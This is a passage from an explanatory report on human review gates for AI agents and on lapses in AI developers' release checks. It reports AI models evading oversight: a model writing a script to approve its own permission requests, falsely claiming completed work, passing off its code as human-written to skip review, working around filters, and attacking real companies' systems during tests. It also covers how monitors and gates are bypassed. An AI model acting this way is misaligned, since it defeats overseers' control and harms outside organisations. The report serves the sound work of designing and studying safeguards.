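*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tracks how often projects merged pull requests without human review over time. The researchers chose 3,000 public repositories that contained both agent-written and human-written pull requests, could trace 2,860 of them, and collected their full histories up to February 2026. They identified agents by account names and other standard traces. In mid-2025, projects merged over half of agent-written pull requests with no human review. By February 2026, this had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the 14% for human-written ones.

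| | Pull requests counted | Counted as unreviewed if | Agent-written or AI-assisted | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues | Merged or not, in the same projects | No person took part in a recorded review | 69.9% | 69.2% |
| Gao and colleagues | Merged, submitted from people's accounts | Nobody but the submitter and AI bots commented or reviewed | 79.0% | 19.8% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Merged, early 2026 | No person reviewed it, including the one who launched the agent | about 12% | about 14% |

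The fall to 12% is the most encouraging result and the most recent. But Agarwal and colleagues counted a pull request as reviewed even when the only person involved was its author or the developer who had launched the agent. Averaged across projects over the whole period, this was the only human review for 40.1% of agent-written pull requests and 21.5% of human-written ones. Someone else took part in reviewing about 25% of the agent-written pull requests and 48% of the human-written ones.

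People can reasonably disagree about whether the developer who launched the agent should count as a second person. They didn't write the code, so they may notice mistakes that an author would miss. But they also want the task finished, and if they described it wrongly, they will probably read the result with the same misunderstanding. GitHub takes the stricter view for its own agent, Copilot. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a repository requires approvals, approval from the person who asked Copilot for the change doesn't count.

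Results from AIDev depend heavily on the choice of projects and definitions. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), another study of AIDev, was limited to projects with at least 500 stars. Only 1,249 of its 11,048 closed agent-written pull requests (11%) had no human comment of any kind.

All these studies can miss a reviewer who reads a change and merges it without leaving a comment. They also don't establish which projects required a review, so they measure unreviewed merges rather than bypasses. A hobby project with one maintainer, for example, has no second person to ask. Gao and colleagues found guidelines on AI agents in only 19 of the 145 repositories whose documents they examined. Private companies may be stricter than public projects, or under more pressure to ship, but this research can't show which.

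### Protected branches

A project can set its software to block merges of unreviewed code. On GitHub, an administrator can mark the main version as a *protected branch* and require a certain number of approvals. GitHub's *About protected branches* explains that collaborators can then change that version only through a pull request approved by enough authorised reviewers. Anyone who tries to merge without the approvals gets an error message. This architecture-enforced gate applies equally to people and agents.

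Someone could get a harmless change approved and then add something else to it. An administrator can prevent this with either of two optional GitHub settings. One cancels an approval if the code changes afterwards, and the other requires the latest version to be approved by someone other than the last person to edit it.

By default, the rules don't apply to administrators, so an agent working through an administrator's account may be exempt too. Administrators can also exempt particular people and teams, an option GitHub (2021) introduced with the example of an automated process that needs to change a repository without opening a pull request. In 2021, that process would typically have been a script that did the same thing every time. The exemption is much riskier for an AI agent, which may do something different on each run.

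Required tests can also be bypassed. GitHub counts a skipped test as meeting the requirement for merging. Anyone with permission to change the repository can also mark a test as passed, unless the project accepts results only from a particular program. An agent with this permission could therefore mark a failing test as passed without fixing the code, though it would still need the required approvals.

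Some code also runs before anyone merges it, because testing a pull request means running it. The automated jobs that run these tests often hold passwords or have permission to change the repository, so GitHub made them wait for a person's approval whenever Copilot submitted code, as it does for strangers who contribute to open-source projects. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that lets administrators drop this step, because waiting slowed down the work. A project that uses the setting can still require review before merging, but a harmful change could misuse the jobs' passwords during the tests.

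### A second check at deployment

A protected branch controls what enters the main version of the code, but not what runs in production. An engineer could build a program from unreviewed code on a laptop and install it directly. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in 2024, describes the company's separate check to prevent this. Borg is the system that runs most of Google's software across its data centres.

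The check depends on evidence from code review and the build. For most of Google's code, at least one engineer other than the author must approve each change. An isolated build system that engineers can't tamper with then turns the code into a program and issues a signed certificate. The certificate records which code went in and includes a digital fingerprint of the program. If anyone alters the program afterwards, the fingerprint no longer matches.

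When someone asks Borg to start the program, Borg checks this evidence against a policy for that service. By default, the policy requires that the code came from the official repository and that any settings supplied at launch went through the same review. If the program fails the check, Borg won't start it or give it the credentials it needs to reach other services. The check applies even to people authorised to deploy, and changing the policy itself requires a review.

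Google designed the system to guard against insiders, meaning an employee acting alone or an attacker using an employee's account. It doesn't depend on the person's intentions, so it should work just as well against an AI agent using an engineer's access. Borg would block unreviewed code that the agent wrote and tried to run.

The check doesn't guarantee that every change was properly reviewed. Google writes that submitting code to the repository "generally implies" that someone reviewed it, but no certificate can prove that the reviewer read it properly. Services without access to sensitive data can have looser policies, and a few services have opted out of the check at deployment. Google uses other controls for some work that doesn't suit review in advance, such as constantly changing machine-learning code. Third-party code that Google imports often hasn't had the same review.

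A deployment check also wouldn't necessarily have prevented the Cost Explorer outage or the loss of PocketOS's database. In both cases, an agent deleted something already running or stored, which doesn't require starting a new program. An organisation needs separate limits on who can delete live systems and data.

### Emergency access and the review afterwards

If a service fails at three in the morning, waiting for a colleague to wake up and read the fix may do more harm than installing it unreviewed. Many organisations therefore provide *break-glass access*, which lets someone skip the review gate in a way that others will notice. The name comes from the glass that people break to reach a fire alarm.

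At Google, a developer can override the deployment check by setting an emergency flag and giving a reason. The system saves the reason with a reference to a snapshot of the code, and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service. It also checks running programs at least once a day and alerts the service's owners to any that don't meet the current policy, including those started in an emergency. The owners should therefore keep getting alerts about an emergency fix that nobody has reviewed.

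Google sells customers a similar feature for their own systems. Google's *Deploy only what you trust* explains that a customer can mark a deployment as "breakglass", and the mark then appears in the audit logs so that the customer's incident team can review the deployment. Someone still has to do that review. An organisation could assign it to a named person with a deadline, who would either send the fix through normal review or remove it. Otherwise the emergency version may stay in production.

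AI agents complicate this arrangement because fixing outages quickly is an obvious use for them. An agent with an engineer's full permissions might be able to set the emergency flag itself and write a convincing reason, and the log entry would look like the engineer's own decision. Allowing only people to set the flag would prevent this, but it would add a short delay while somebody reads what the agent proposes.

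Reviewing a change afterwards also helps only if someone can still undo it. A team can replace bad code the next morning, but it may not be able to recover a deleted database if the agent also deleted the backups. Emergency access therefore shouldn't include permission to delete both a database and its backups.

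## How have AI developers' own release checks been skipped?

AI developers have to review their models as well as the code around them. They normally test a new model before releasing it, and can hold it back if it does badly. But some models have reached users or outside computers before the checks were finished, and staff have changed a released product's behaviour without anyone reviewing the change.

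### What developers check, and when

A single check before launch isn't enough, because a model can affect the world at several points. The company's own staff may start using it well before launch, followed by selected partners and outside testers, and then the public. After launch, the company can still change the product by editing the model's instructions or the filters that screen its answers.

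The most extensive published checks come just before launch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is over 200 pages long and covers tests in seven areas. Among other things, the tests check whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, how well it attacks computer systems, whether it refuses harmful requests and whether it ignores limits set by its users. Outside organisations run some of the tests, and their findings contribute to the decision to launch.

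Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra filters for biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is only for vetted users. Anthropic therefore approves a model together with its safeguards and group of users, and a change to any of these can make the approval out of date.

Some checks come much earlier, during training. Developers give a model many practice tasks and reward it for doing well, so a task it can pass by cheating teaches it to cheat. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company's review of these tasks fell behind in spring 2026. Staff were producing tasks faster than the system could vet them, and a person had to rule on each task the automated monitors flagged.

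In April Anthropic froze all changes to the tasks for about a month. During the freeze it found problems in over 10% of the tasks in use, and it returned those to training only after staff had fixed them. As with the overloaded reviewers described earlier, Anthropic's checks could not keep up, but it stopped new work until they could, which few offices would do. Even so, some human reviewers dismissed the monitors' warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed tasks in training for longer than necessary. These reviewers may not have properly checked the warnings, or they may have made honest mistakes.

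### Edits to a live chatbot

A chatbot's *system prompt* is the set of standing instructions a company gives the model before each conversation. Editing it takes minutes and requires no retraining, but can change how the chatbot answers everyone.

A model's safety for release can also depend on its system prompt. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 reports that the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models had. Anthropic largely addressed this by updating the system prompt on its website. Anyone who could edit that prompt without review could undo the fix, and the test results in the system card would not reflect the change.

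xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has twice blamed an unreviewed edit for the behaviour of its chatbot, Grok. In February 2025, users noticed that the system prompt told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had made the change believing it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Babuschkin added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture". xAI reversed the change once people had pointed it out.

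In May, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said, in an explanation reproduced by VentureBeat, that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt at around 3.15 a.m. Pacific time, directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The company said its existing review process for prompt changes "was circumvented".

xAI's own account therefore makes the May edit a bypass. The February edit is harder to classify. Babuschkin's explanation suggests that the employee ought to have asked someone, but it doesn't establish that xAI had a review process for prompts at the time. If there was only an expectation that people would ask, there may have been no gate to go round. By May there was one, and it evidently didn't stop a person with the right access from changing the live prompt. Whether that person broke a rule that the software didn't enforce or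 found a way past a technical block, xAI didn't explain.

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub and let the public comment on every change. It also promised to add checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, the company said it would also set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems had missed.

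Only the extra checks could stop an unreviewed edit from taking effect, while publishing the prompt and monitoring help people notice one afterwards. Users found the instruction about Musk and Trump in February because they could already read Grok's prompt, but that didn't prevent the edit in May.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether xAI has kept its most important promise, that a second person will approve prompt changes before they go live. They can check GitHub to see whether the company is publishing prompts, but a published file doesn't prove that this approval happened or that Grok is running the same text. An outside auditor with access to xAI's internal change records could check both.

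### A partner's launch and a disputed exemption

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve new models before users got them. Two disputes about this board came up in spring 2026, during the federal trial in California of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, testified that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 through its Bing search engine in a 2022 test in India before the safety board had evaluated the model, according to a summary by NeuronFeed. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes the deployment as one of the red flags that led OpenAI's directors to briefly fire Altman in 2023.

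By Campbell's account, Microsoft bypassed the board's approval. Microsoft ran the search engine, so once it had a working copy of the model, it could easily launch without waiting for the board. Calling the launch a test may have made waiting seem less necessary, as calling a memo a draft does. But the people typing questions into Bing were real users, so the model's answers could already affect them. The testimony doesn't establish whether anyone at Microsoft thought a small trial was exempt, or knew that it wasn't and went ahead.

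OpenAI's lawyers responded by getting Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. That was useful against Musk, who founded xAI, but it is irrelevant to whether Microsoft waited for the board.

The other dispute was about whether a model needed the board's review at all. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in a recorded deposition that Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model could skip the board (Peters, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, 2026). Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, then the company's general counsel. She found that what Kwon and Altman were saying was "not the same thing" (Shopifreaks, *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath*, 2026).

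Murati then made sure that the model went through the board anyway, according to the news-summary site TokenFeed. If that is right, the review was not skipped in this case. A claimed exemption nearly let the model avoid it, but a senior executive was doubtful enough to ask the lawyer directly. A more junior employee might not have questioned the chief executive's word.

This evidence came out in a bitter lawsuit. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk's lawyers cited Murati and other former OpenAI figures to attack Altman's credibility in cross-examination. Still, Murati was under oath, and her complaint was part of a wider one. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* quotes her concern that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person".

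OpenAI responded to the lawsuit generally by saying that Musk was trying to undermine a competitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. That response doesn't address Murati's account or the launch in India. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he planned to appeal, KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports. But the case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, so the verdict doesn't settle what happened with the safety board.

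Jarmak's advice to keep a written record of every exception would have helped here. If Kwon, who could say what the lawyers had decided, had been required to provide that record, a misunderstanding or a lie would have been much less likely.

### Use inside the company before release

A check before public release comes too late to prevent harm during internal deployment, which is a company's own use of a model it has built. Employees use new models as agents that write the company's code, run its experiments and help build later models. In an April 2026 risk assessment, Anthropic describes the danger as a model using its access to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research.

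Some models are never released, so a check required only before a public launch would never apply to them. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a model it called Model 2, which it didn't intend to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used it heavily for coding and agentic work. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, it was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, then the company's strongest released model.

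Anthropic previously let staff use a new version as soon as it looked ready, based on tests done during training. In February 2026, it added a separate check for Claude Mythos Preview, whose abilities had grown sharply in training. According to the model's system card, for 24 hours only a small group of testers could use the model, and nobody could run it in the company's internal agent tools. During that time, specialists in alignment (whether a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend), interpretability (what happens inside the model) and security ran about a dozen sets of tests.

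Some of the tests used an automated investigator to put the model in awkward situations. Others checked whether the model deliberately underperformed or was skilled at avoiding safeguards. The team replayed a week of real staff requests to coding agents, and security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. The team then combined its findings into a single recommendation, which the company's research leaders reviewed before lifting the block.

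The team found no sign that the model was consistently pursuing goals of its own, and recommended going ahead. The model refused to steal its weights even under pressure. But it was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes claimed to have carried out steps it hadn't or knowingly submitted incorrect proofs. Staff began using it on 24 February.

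Anthropic acknowledges that its review missed the most worrying behaviour it eventually saw in Mythos Preview, which came to light only during monitored use by staff. It says this happened because testers didn't try the model enough on long tasks, the short review window led them to concentrate on blatant failures, and they saw fewer kinds of work because only a small group had access.

In one incident from the later monitoring, an early version of the model tried to start a second agent with its permission checks switched off. When the software blocked this, the model started the agent with the normal checks and wrote a script that pressed the approval key whenever the agent requested permission, so no person was approving the requests. In another case, a user had told the model not to change anything, but it tried to post a comment on GitHub with a command that would also print a message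 saying that nothing had been posted. The software blocked the command.

Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's responses. A day of testing can easily miss behaviour that rare. If the true rate was one in 10,000, a test with 1,000 responses would have about a 10% chance of including an attempt, and testers would need around 30,000 responses for a 95% chance. Anthropic puts the rate of some other behaviour, including clear dishonesty, below two in a million. Testers would need at least 1.5 million responses for a 95% chance of seeing that.

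These figures assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real work and that each response is independent of the others, and neither assumption is quite true. Replaying old requests is an easy way to get a large sample, but it's less likely to reproduce a job that runs for hours and then runs into a broken tool, which is when Mythos Preview was most likely to look for a workaround.

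Even so, a day may be enough for the 24-hour gate to catch what it was designed to catch, which is a model so badly flawed that nobody should give it access to anything. Anthropic said it would repeat the review for future models. The Mythos Preview system card had a separate section on the review, but the June card for Mythos 5 and the September card for Mythos 5.1 do not. Anthropic may still have carried out the review for those models, but readers can't assume it did.

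Later models have also tried to avoid checks during internal use. Anthropic lists several shortcomings of Mythos 5, including an attempt to avoid a second review by claiming that its code came from a human. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 occasionally worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what its user had authorised.

### What the label "internal" can hide

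The 24-hour review left a lot for later monitoring to catch, but thezvi's commentary on Anthropic's August risk report describes a gap in the company's monitoring of its own AI use. An employee whose AI use wasn't monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with access to very sensitive resources. The task involved starting more agents, and because of some old instructions, those agents ran without permission checks or monitoring.

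Staff found out when the agent, apparently by accident, deleted other people's jobs. A less noticeable mistake might have gone undetected for much longer. Anthropic wrote in the report that its monitoring "still doesn't cover all employees", though it was working on this.

A second gap gave outsiders access to Anthropic's models without some of the safety filters. Anthropic pays people through outside vendors to talk to its models and rate the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant only for internal use was applied to this traffic. The setting switched off the filters against help with biological and chemical weapons, and the logging that would have shown what they had missed. This lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with those filters, until April 2026. Around 50,000 people had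 access and held about 133 million exchanges with the models.

Anthropic had released its models on the basis that the filters would be running, but they weren't running for these users. No human reviewer was skipped, because the filters are automatic. The vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of them had no screening that could stop even a fairly unskilled person who wanted to make a known weapon. The setting may have been reasonable for a few trusted employees, but it also covered a group the size of a town, and nobody seems to have noticed this for almost a year.

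The missing logs made this harder to fix. When a filter has stopped blocking but still logs what it would have blocked, an organisation can review those logs later. Here the only way to find dangerous conversations was to go back to the raw transcripts.

### Early access and a late risk discussion

Partners can also receive a model before the developer publishes its risk assessment. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that this happened with Mythos Preview.

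Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for dangerous models, required the company to publish a discussion of the risks when it "publicly deployed" a model significantly more capable than those in its last risk report. The company also had to publish one within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use posed significant risks beyond those of its public models.

Staff started using Mythos Preview on 24 February. Anthropic published its discussion 42 days later, on 7 April, the day it announced the model. According to Anthropic, many of its launch partners had already been using the model for several weeks by then. They included Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and other companies whose software much of the internet depends on.

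The post argues that giving the model to these partners was probably a public deployment, so the discussion was late. It treats the 30-day rule as unclear, because the 30 days began only when Anthropic decided that the model was risky enough to count, and the policy set no deadline for that decision. A company could comply with such a rule by delaying the decision.

No reply under the post is identified as Anthropic's. One commenter defends the company by arguing that "public deployment" naturally means the public can use a model, and the public couldn't use this one. Others reply that Anthropic cited the public-deployment rule in its system card to explain why it had published the discussion. Another commenter is tired of the company making ambiguous commitments and then adopting the narrowest reading.

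The commenter's reading of "public" is the ordinary one, and it makes a clear violation hard to establish. It also leaves a large gap in the policy, since a model could go to dozens of outside companies without triggering the rule. A late discussion also isn't quite a bypass of review, because the policy required Anthropic to publish something but didn't require anyone to read and approve it before the partners got access. The post's author considers the details fairly unimportant, but worries about a company that has trouble following its own checklist when the questions are this easy.

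### "Only a test"

Release checks can cause harm outside the company. Developers test how dangerous a model is by having it attack computer systems in a closed environment, usually with its normal safeguards turned off. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from such an environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own past tests.

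In the first results from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations in six of the 141,006 test runs in which they could have reached the internet. In each exercise, the model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's computers. Its instructions said that everything was simulated and that it had no internet access, but the access was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that had built the exercises.

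The three models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and continued after recognising that it was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. An unreleased research model broke into one company's application and stopped when it realised that the target was unrelated to the exercise.

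In August 2026, Anthropic found a fourth incident, unnoticed since January, among test runs that its first search had missed. A much wider search afterwards found no other case as serious. Anthropic managed to reach two of the organisations affected in the first three cases, and neither had detected the intrusion.

In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, since the models had been told something false. It partly withdrew that view in September. After rerunning parts of the tests with altered evidence, it concluded that the models had tended to explain away signs that the systems were real, and had been reckless in pursuing the task. When the researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that it wasn't in a simulation, it mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

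Both explanations are needed. A properly sealed environment would have prevented all four incidents, whatever the models were inclined to do. But a more cautious model would have stopped when it found that it could reach the internet, and the next misconfiguration may happen where more is at stake.

Anthropic's case was mainly a missing check rather than a bypassed one. The barrier was open from the start, whereas OpenAI's models broke through a working barrier, which is closer to a bypass. Anthropic did not intend for a person to approve each of the models' commands, since the targets were meant to be imaginary. It also seems not to have firmly required anyone to confirm that the environment was sealed before a run began. Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and that its work on monitoring internal agents had overlooked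 evaluations, especially those run by outside firms.

The affected companies could fairly see it differently, because the models acted on the outside world before anyone had decided whether and how to release them. The tests were part of making that decision. Anthropic's release process had assumed that testing happens before a model can affect the outside world. A model that can break into computers could do so during its first test, so that test needs its own check beforehand.

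Anthropic has since added several safeguards. Before each evaluation, someone should now verify that the environment is isolated and that the exercise can be solved, because a model given an impossible task tends to look for a solution outside the exercise. In the company's own tests, a program checks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also asked outside testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of statements of fact, which may turn out to be false.

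A model's own statements can still mislead a monitor. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors against the earlier incidents, the ones that block actions as they happen reliably caught them. But a monitor that read the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model kept writing that everything was simulated and the monitor treated this as true. Human reviewers make the same mistake when they trust a covering note that says the work has already been checked.

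### What the law says about internal use and testing

Companies wrote most of these rules for themselves, but some now have legal force. Anthropic says its compliance framework is meant to satisfy California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used internally gets around the developer's oversight. The framework must also cover how the developer reviews its risk assessments when deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". Developers must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of internal use, and a company that breaks its own framework can be fined.

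The law also defines deployment more clearly than Anthropic's policy did. Making a model available to a third party counts as deployment unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. So giving a partner access to a model to find flaws in the partner's own software is deployment, even if the public can't use the model, but giving an outside firm access to run safety tests is not.

The EU code is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those who follow it should assess serious risks throughout a model's life, with lighter evaluations at chosen points during development and a full assessment before the model goes on the European market. But a model like Model 2 may never go on the market, so the deadline for its full assessment may never arrive.

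Testing is more contentious in Europe because the AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market or into service. A developer could argue that the exclusion covers the cybersecurity incidents, since they happened during tests of unreleased models. But the exclusion doesn't extend to "testing in real world conditions", and a regulator could reply that these tests reached real companies' systems.

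The developer has a decent case that this was not real-world testing under the Act, which defines such testing as something an organisation does outside a laboratory or simulation in order to gather data. Nobody planned to test these models on strangers' computers. But if that argument succeeds, a company that deliberately tests a system in the real world would have legal duties that don't apply when a sealed test reaches outside computers by accident. Those duties would then be missing when nobody has warned the people affected or prepared to stop the test.

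SB 53 requires a developer to describe its review of internal use, but lets the developer decide what the review consists of and how long it lasts. Anthropic's 24 hours of testing would qualify, and a short meeting might too.

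## When does a gate built into the system hold where a written rule fails?

A written rule works only if people know it, remember it at the right moment and choose to follow it. In survey results reported by Fortune (2026), 34% of workers didn't know which AI tools their employer had approved. Only 21% said they had ever received a warning about AI policy, although 78% of executives wanted to discipline people for using unapproved tools.

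A gate built into software doesn't rely on people remembering a rule, but it enforces only what somebody set it up to enforce. Built-in gates and written rules have both failed in the cases described so far.

| Case | What should have prevented it | Why it didn't | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges' draft rulings | Review practice in chambers | Someone docketed an early draft | Rules: a written AI ban, an extra reviewer, printed cases |
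| False citations in *Lacey* | A block on AI tools, and the lawyers' duty to check | The AI text came by email, and each lawyer left the check to another | A financial penalty, but no required change |
| Ars Technica's false quotations | A written AI policy | A reporter took a paraphrase for a quotation | Rules: a public version of the policy |
| Summer Yue's inbox | An instruction to the agent | The instruction probably dropped out of the agent's context | None known |
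| Amazon's Cost Explorer | The limits of an engineer's role | The role allowed more than expected | Mandatory peer review for production access |
| PocketOS's database | A delay on deletions | The delay didn't cover the route the agent took | Technical: a broader delay |
| Grok's prompt, May 2025 | A review process for prompt changes | Someone changed the live prompt without it | Both: a promised block on unreviewed edits, plus publication and monitoring |
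| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | A test environment with no internet access | The access was open by mistake | Both: software that blocks escapes, plus a check before each run |

Four of the eight cases already had a technical control. K&L Gates blocked AI tools, Amazon limited what its engineers' roles could do, Railway delayed deletions, and Anthropic meant to seal its test environment. Each control either had a gap or covered a different step from the one that caused the damage.

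The judges and Ars Technica had relied on rules and mostly responded with clearer or stricter ones, while Railway and Anthropic changed their software. This difference may reflect what each of them could change more than what works best. Railway runs its own deletion service, but a judge's staff use a filing system that other people maintain. Eight publicised failures also can't show which kind of gate fails more often, because the outputs a gate stops are rarely reported.

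### Four tests for a gate

Four questions help to predict whether a gate will hold:

1. Does every route to the effect pass the gate?
2. Can the person or agent under review change the gate?
3. Do they hold credentials that work without approval?
4. Do exceptions expire and leave a record?

The questions about routes and changes restate Anderson's 1972 conditions that a check must always run and must be tamper-proof. A credential that works without approval is another route around the gate. It deserves its own question because people who list routes tend to list the steps in a process and miss things like an access token in an old settings file.

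Official advice on AI agents now covers all four points. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which handles cyber security for the Australian government, issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) jointly with five partner agencies, including CISA and the NSA in the United States.

ASD's advice on routes, much like Saltzer and Schroeder's in 1975, is to check every request as it happens instead of relying on an earlier decision. The judges' review practice fails the test about routes because staff could docket a file that no one had reviewed. A protected branch on GitHub covers merges, but not a program that an engineer installs directly. Google's deployment check covers direct installation too, but not the deletion of a database.

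The guidance advises organisations to prevent agents from altering their own privileges. System designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, and a person should review any request to delete logs. A protected branch holds against ordinary contributors but not against administrators, who can change its settings. The approval also has to come from somewhere the agent can't reach. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview left the gate in place but forged the reviewer's answer by writing a script to press the approval key. Approval given on the reviewer's own phone would have been harder to forge.

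Credentials are probably the most common weakness. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US standards agency, describes people giving agents their own passwords, or long-lived keys that work for anyone who holds them. People often leave such keys unprotected in settings files and logs. PocketOS's token and the Cost Explorer role both have this weakness.

For high-impact actions, ASD recommends *just-in-time credentials*, which a system issues when an agent needs them and which expire when the job is complete. If a person has to approve each credential, the agent can't act before asking. This only helps if the credential is narrow, because one that gave access to everything in production for an hour would still have let an agent delete Cost Explorer's environment.

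Under the guidance, agents shouldn't pass on authority without approval unless the grant expires and has a recorded chain of who gave it to whom. Google's emergency override leaves a record and keeps alerting the service's owners, although the unreviewed program can keep running. An exemption that depends on one executive's word, like the one in Mira Murati's testimony about OpenAI, has no expiry date or reliable record.

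The guidance is sensible, but its scenarios are hypothetical and it doesn't measure how well any of these controls work. It also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and many companies already use them for riskier or more sensitive work.

American standards are less advanced. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper from February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how to give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will need. They also asked how to tie a person's approval to a particular agent's identity. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NCCoE's project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments.

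A September 2026 executive order tells federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" (SI) in place of "AI". NIST is also preparing sets of security controls for single agents and for groups of agents. By late October, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* included an outline for predictive AI but no draft for agents.

### Tracing an agent's authority back to a person

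Agents can start other agents, which makes it hard to tell who authorised an action. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026), a paper by two Huawei researchers, proposes an automatic check. The system would look up the delegation relationship at each request instead of writing a permission once into an access token.

Under their framework, an agent may open a file only if two conditions hold at that moment. An unbroken chain of delegations must connect the agent to a person who may open the file, and the agent must have an active session in the part of the organisation that the file belongs to. If someone cancels a delegation or it expires, the chain breaks and the agent loses access.

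The framework has six types of delegation. A person can hand over all their authority or only part of it, attach conditions such as a location, set a time limit, restrict how many times agents may pass the authority on, or require several people to agree first.

In the paper's main example, a developer called Alice delegates a task to a planning agent. The planner lets one agent read a design document and another write code to the repository. If the document contains a hidden instruction to publish the code, the reading agent can't obey it, because its chain of delegated permissions covers only reading.

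That protection is useful but incomplete. The reading agent could still tell the planner that the task requires publishing the code, and the planner could pass this on to the agent with write permission. Every check would then pass, even though nobody had judged whether the code should be published.

The requirement for several people to agree comes closest to a review gate, but the researchers leave it to a separate trusted check before the delegation takes effect. Two people could therefore approve an agent's authority without seeing anything the agent then does. An organisation that wanted them to review the result would have to delegate each important action separately.

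Ibrahim and Li prove that, under stated assumptions, every permission an agent receives traces back to an authorised person. This guarantee holds only if every attempted access goes through software that consults the framework, so it doesn't cover an agent with a password that works elsewhere. In their speed tests on synthetic data modelled on Google Drive and Slack, the median check took under seven milliseconds, even with more than 780,000 recorded relationships. In the largest tests, the agent rules roughly doubled the average check time, because a few checks were much slower. These delays are negligible compared with the time a person needs to approve anything.

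### How built-in gates fail

Roles tend to become too broad because someone whose role is too narrow can't do their job and complains that day, while an overly broad role goes unnoticed until something goes wrong. ASD gives the hypothetical example of a purchasing agent with wide access to finances, email and contracts, whose permissions the organisation checks only when it first installs the agent. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent made the changes.

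Exemptions for administrators are harder to avoid, because someone has to be able to repair the gate when it breaks. They become more dangerous when the administrator runs an agent from the same account. NIST points out that an agent with a local user's account can impersonate that user and has broad access. Administrators can reduce this risk by keeping a separate account for repairs and never running an agent from it.

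An organisation also can't put a gate on systems it doesn't control. It can require approval before anyone changes its own database, but not before someone else's website accepts a form. The nearest substitute is a gate on traffic leaving its own network, and ASD lists outgoing network traffic among the actions that may need a person's approval. Such a gate would cover an agent on the organisation's network but not the same agent on an employee's home computer.

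Adding approvals to close these gaps can cause approval fatigue. According to NIST, some developers are working on "flight plans" to reduce it, which let a user approve a set of actions in advance. A user may read one plan more carefully than 50 separate prompts, but something then has to make the agent keep to the plan.

### Do strict blocks push work elsewhere?

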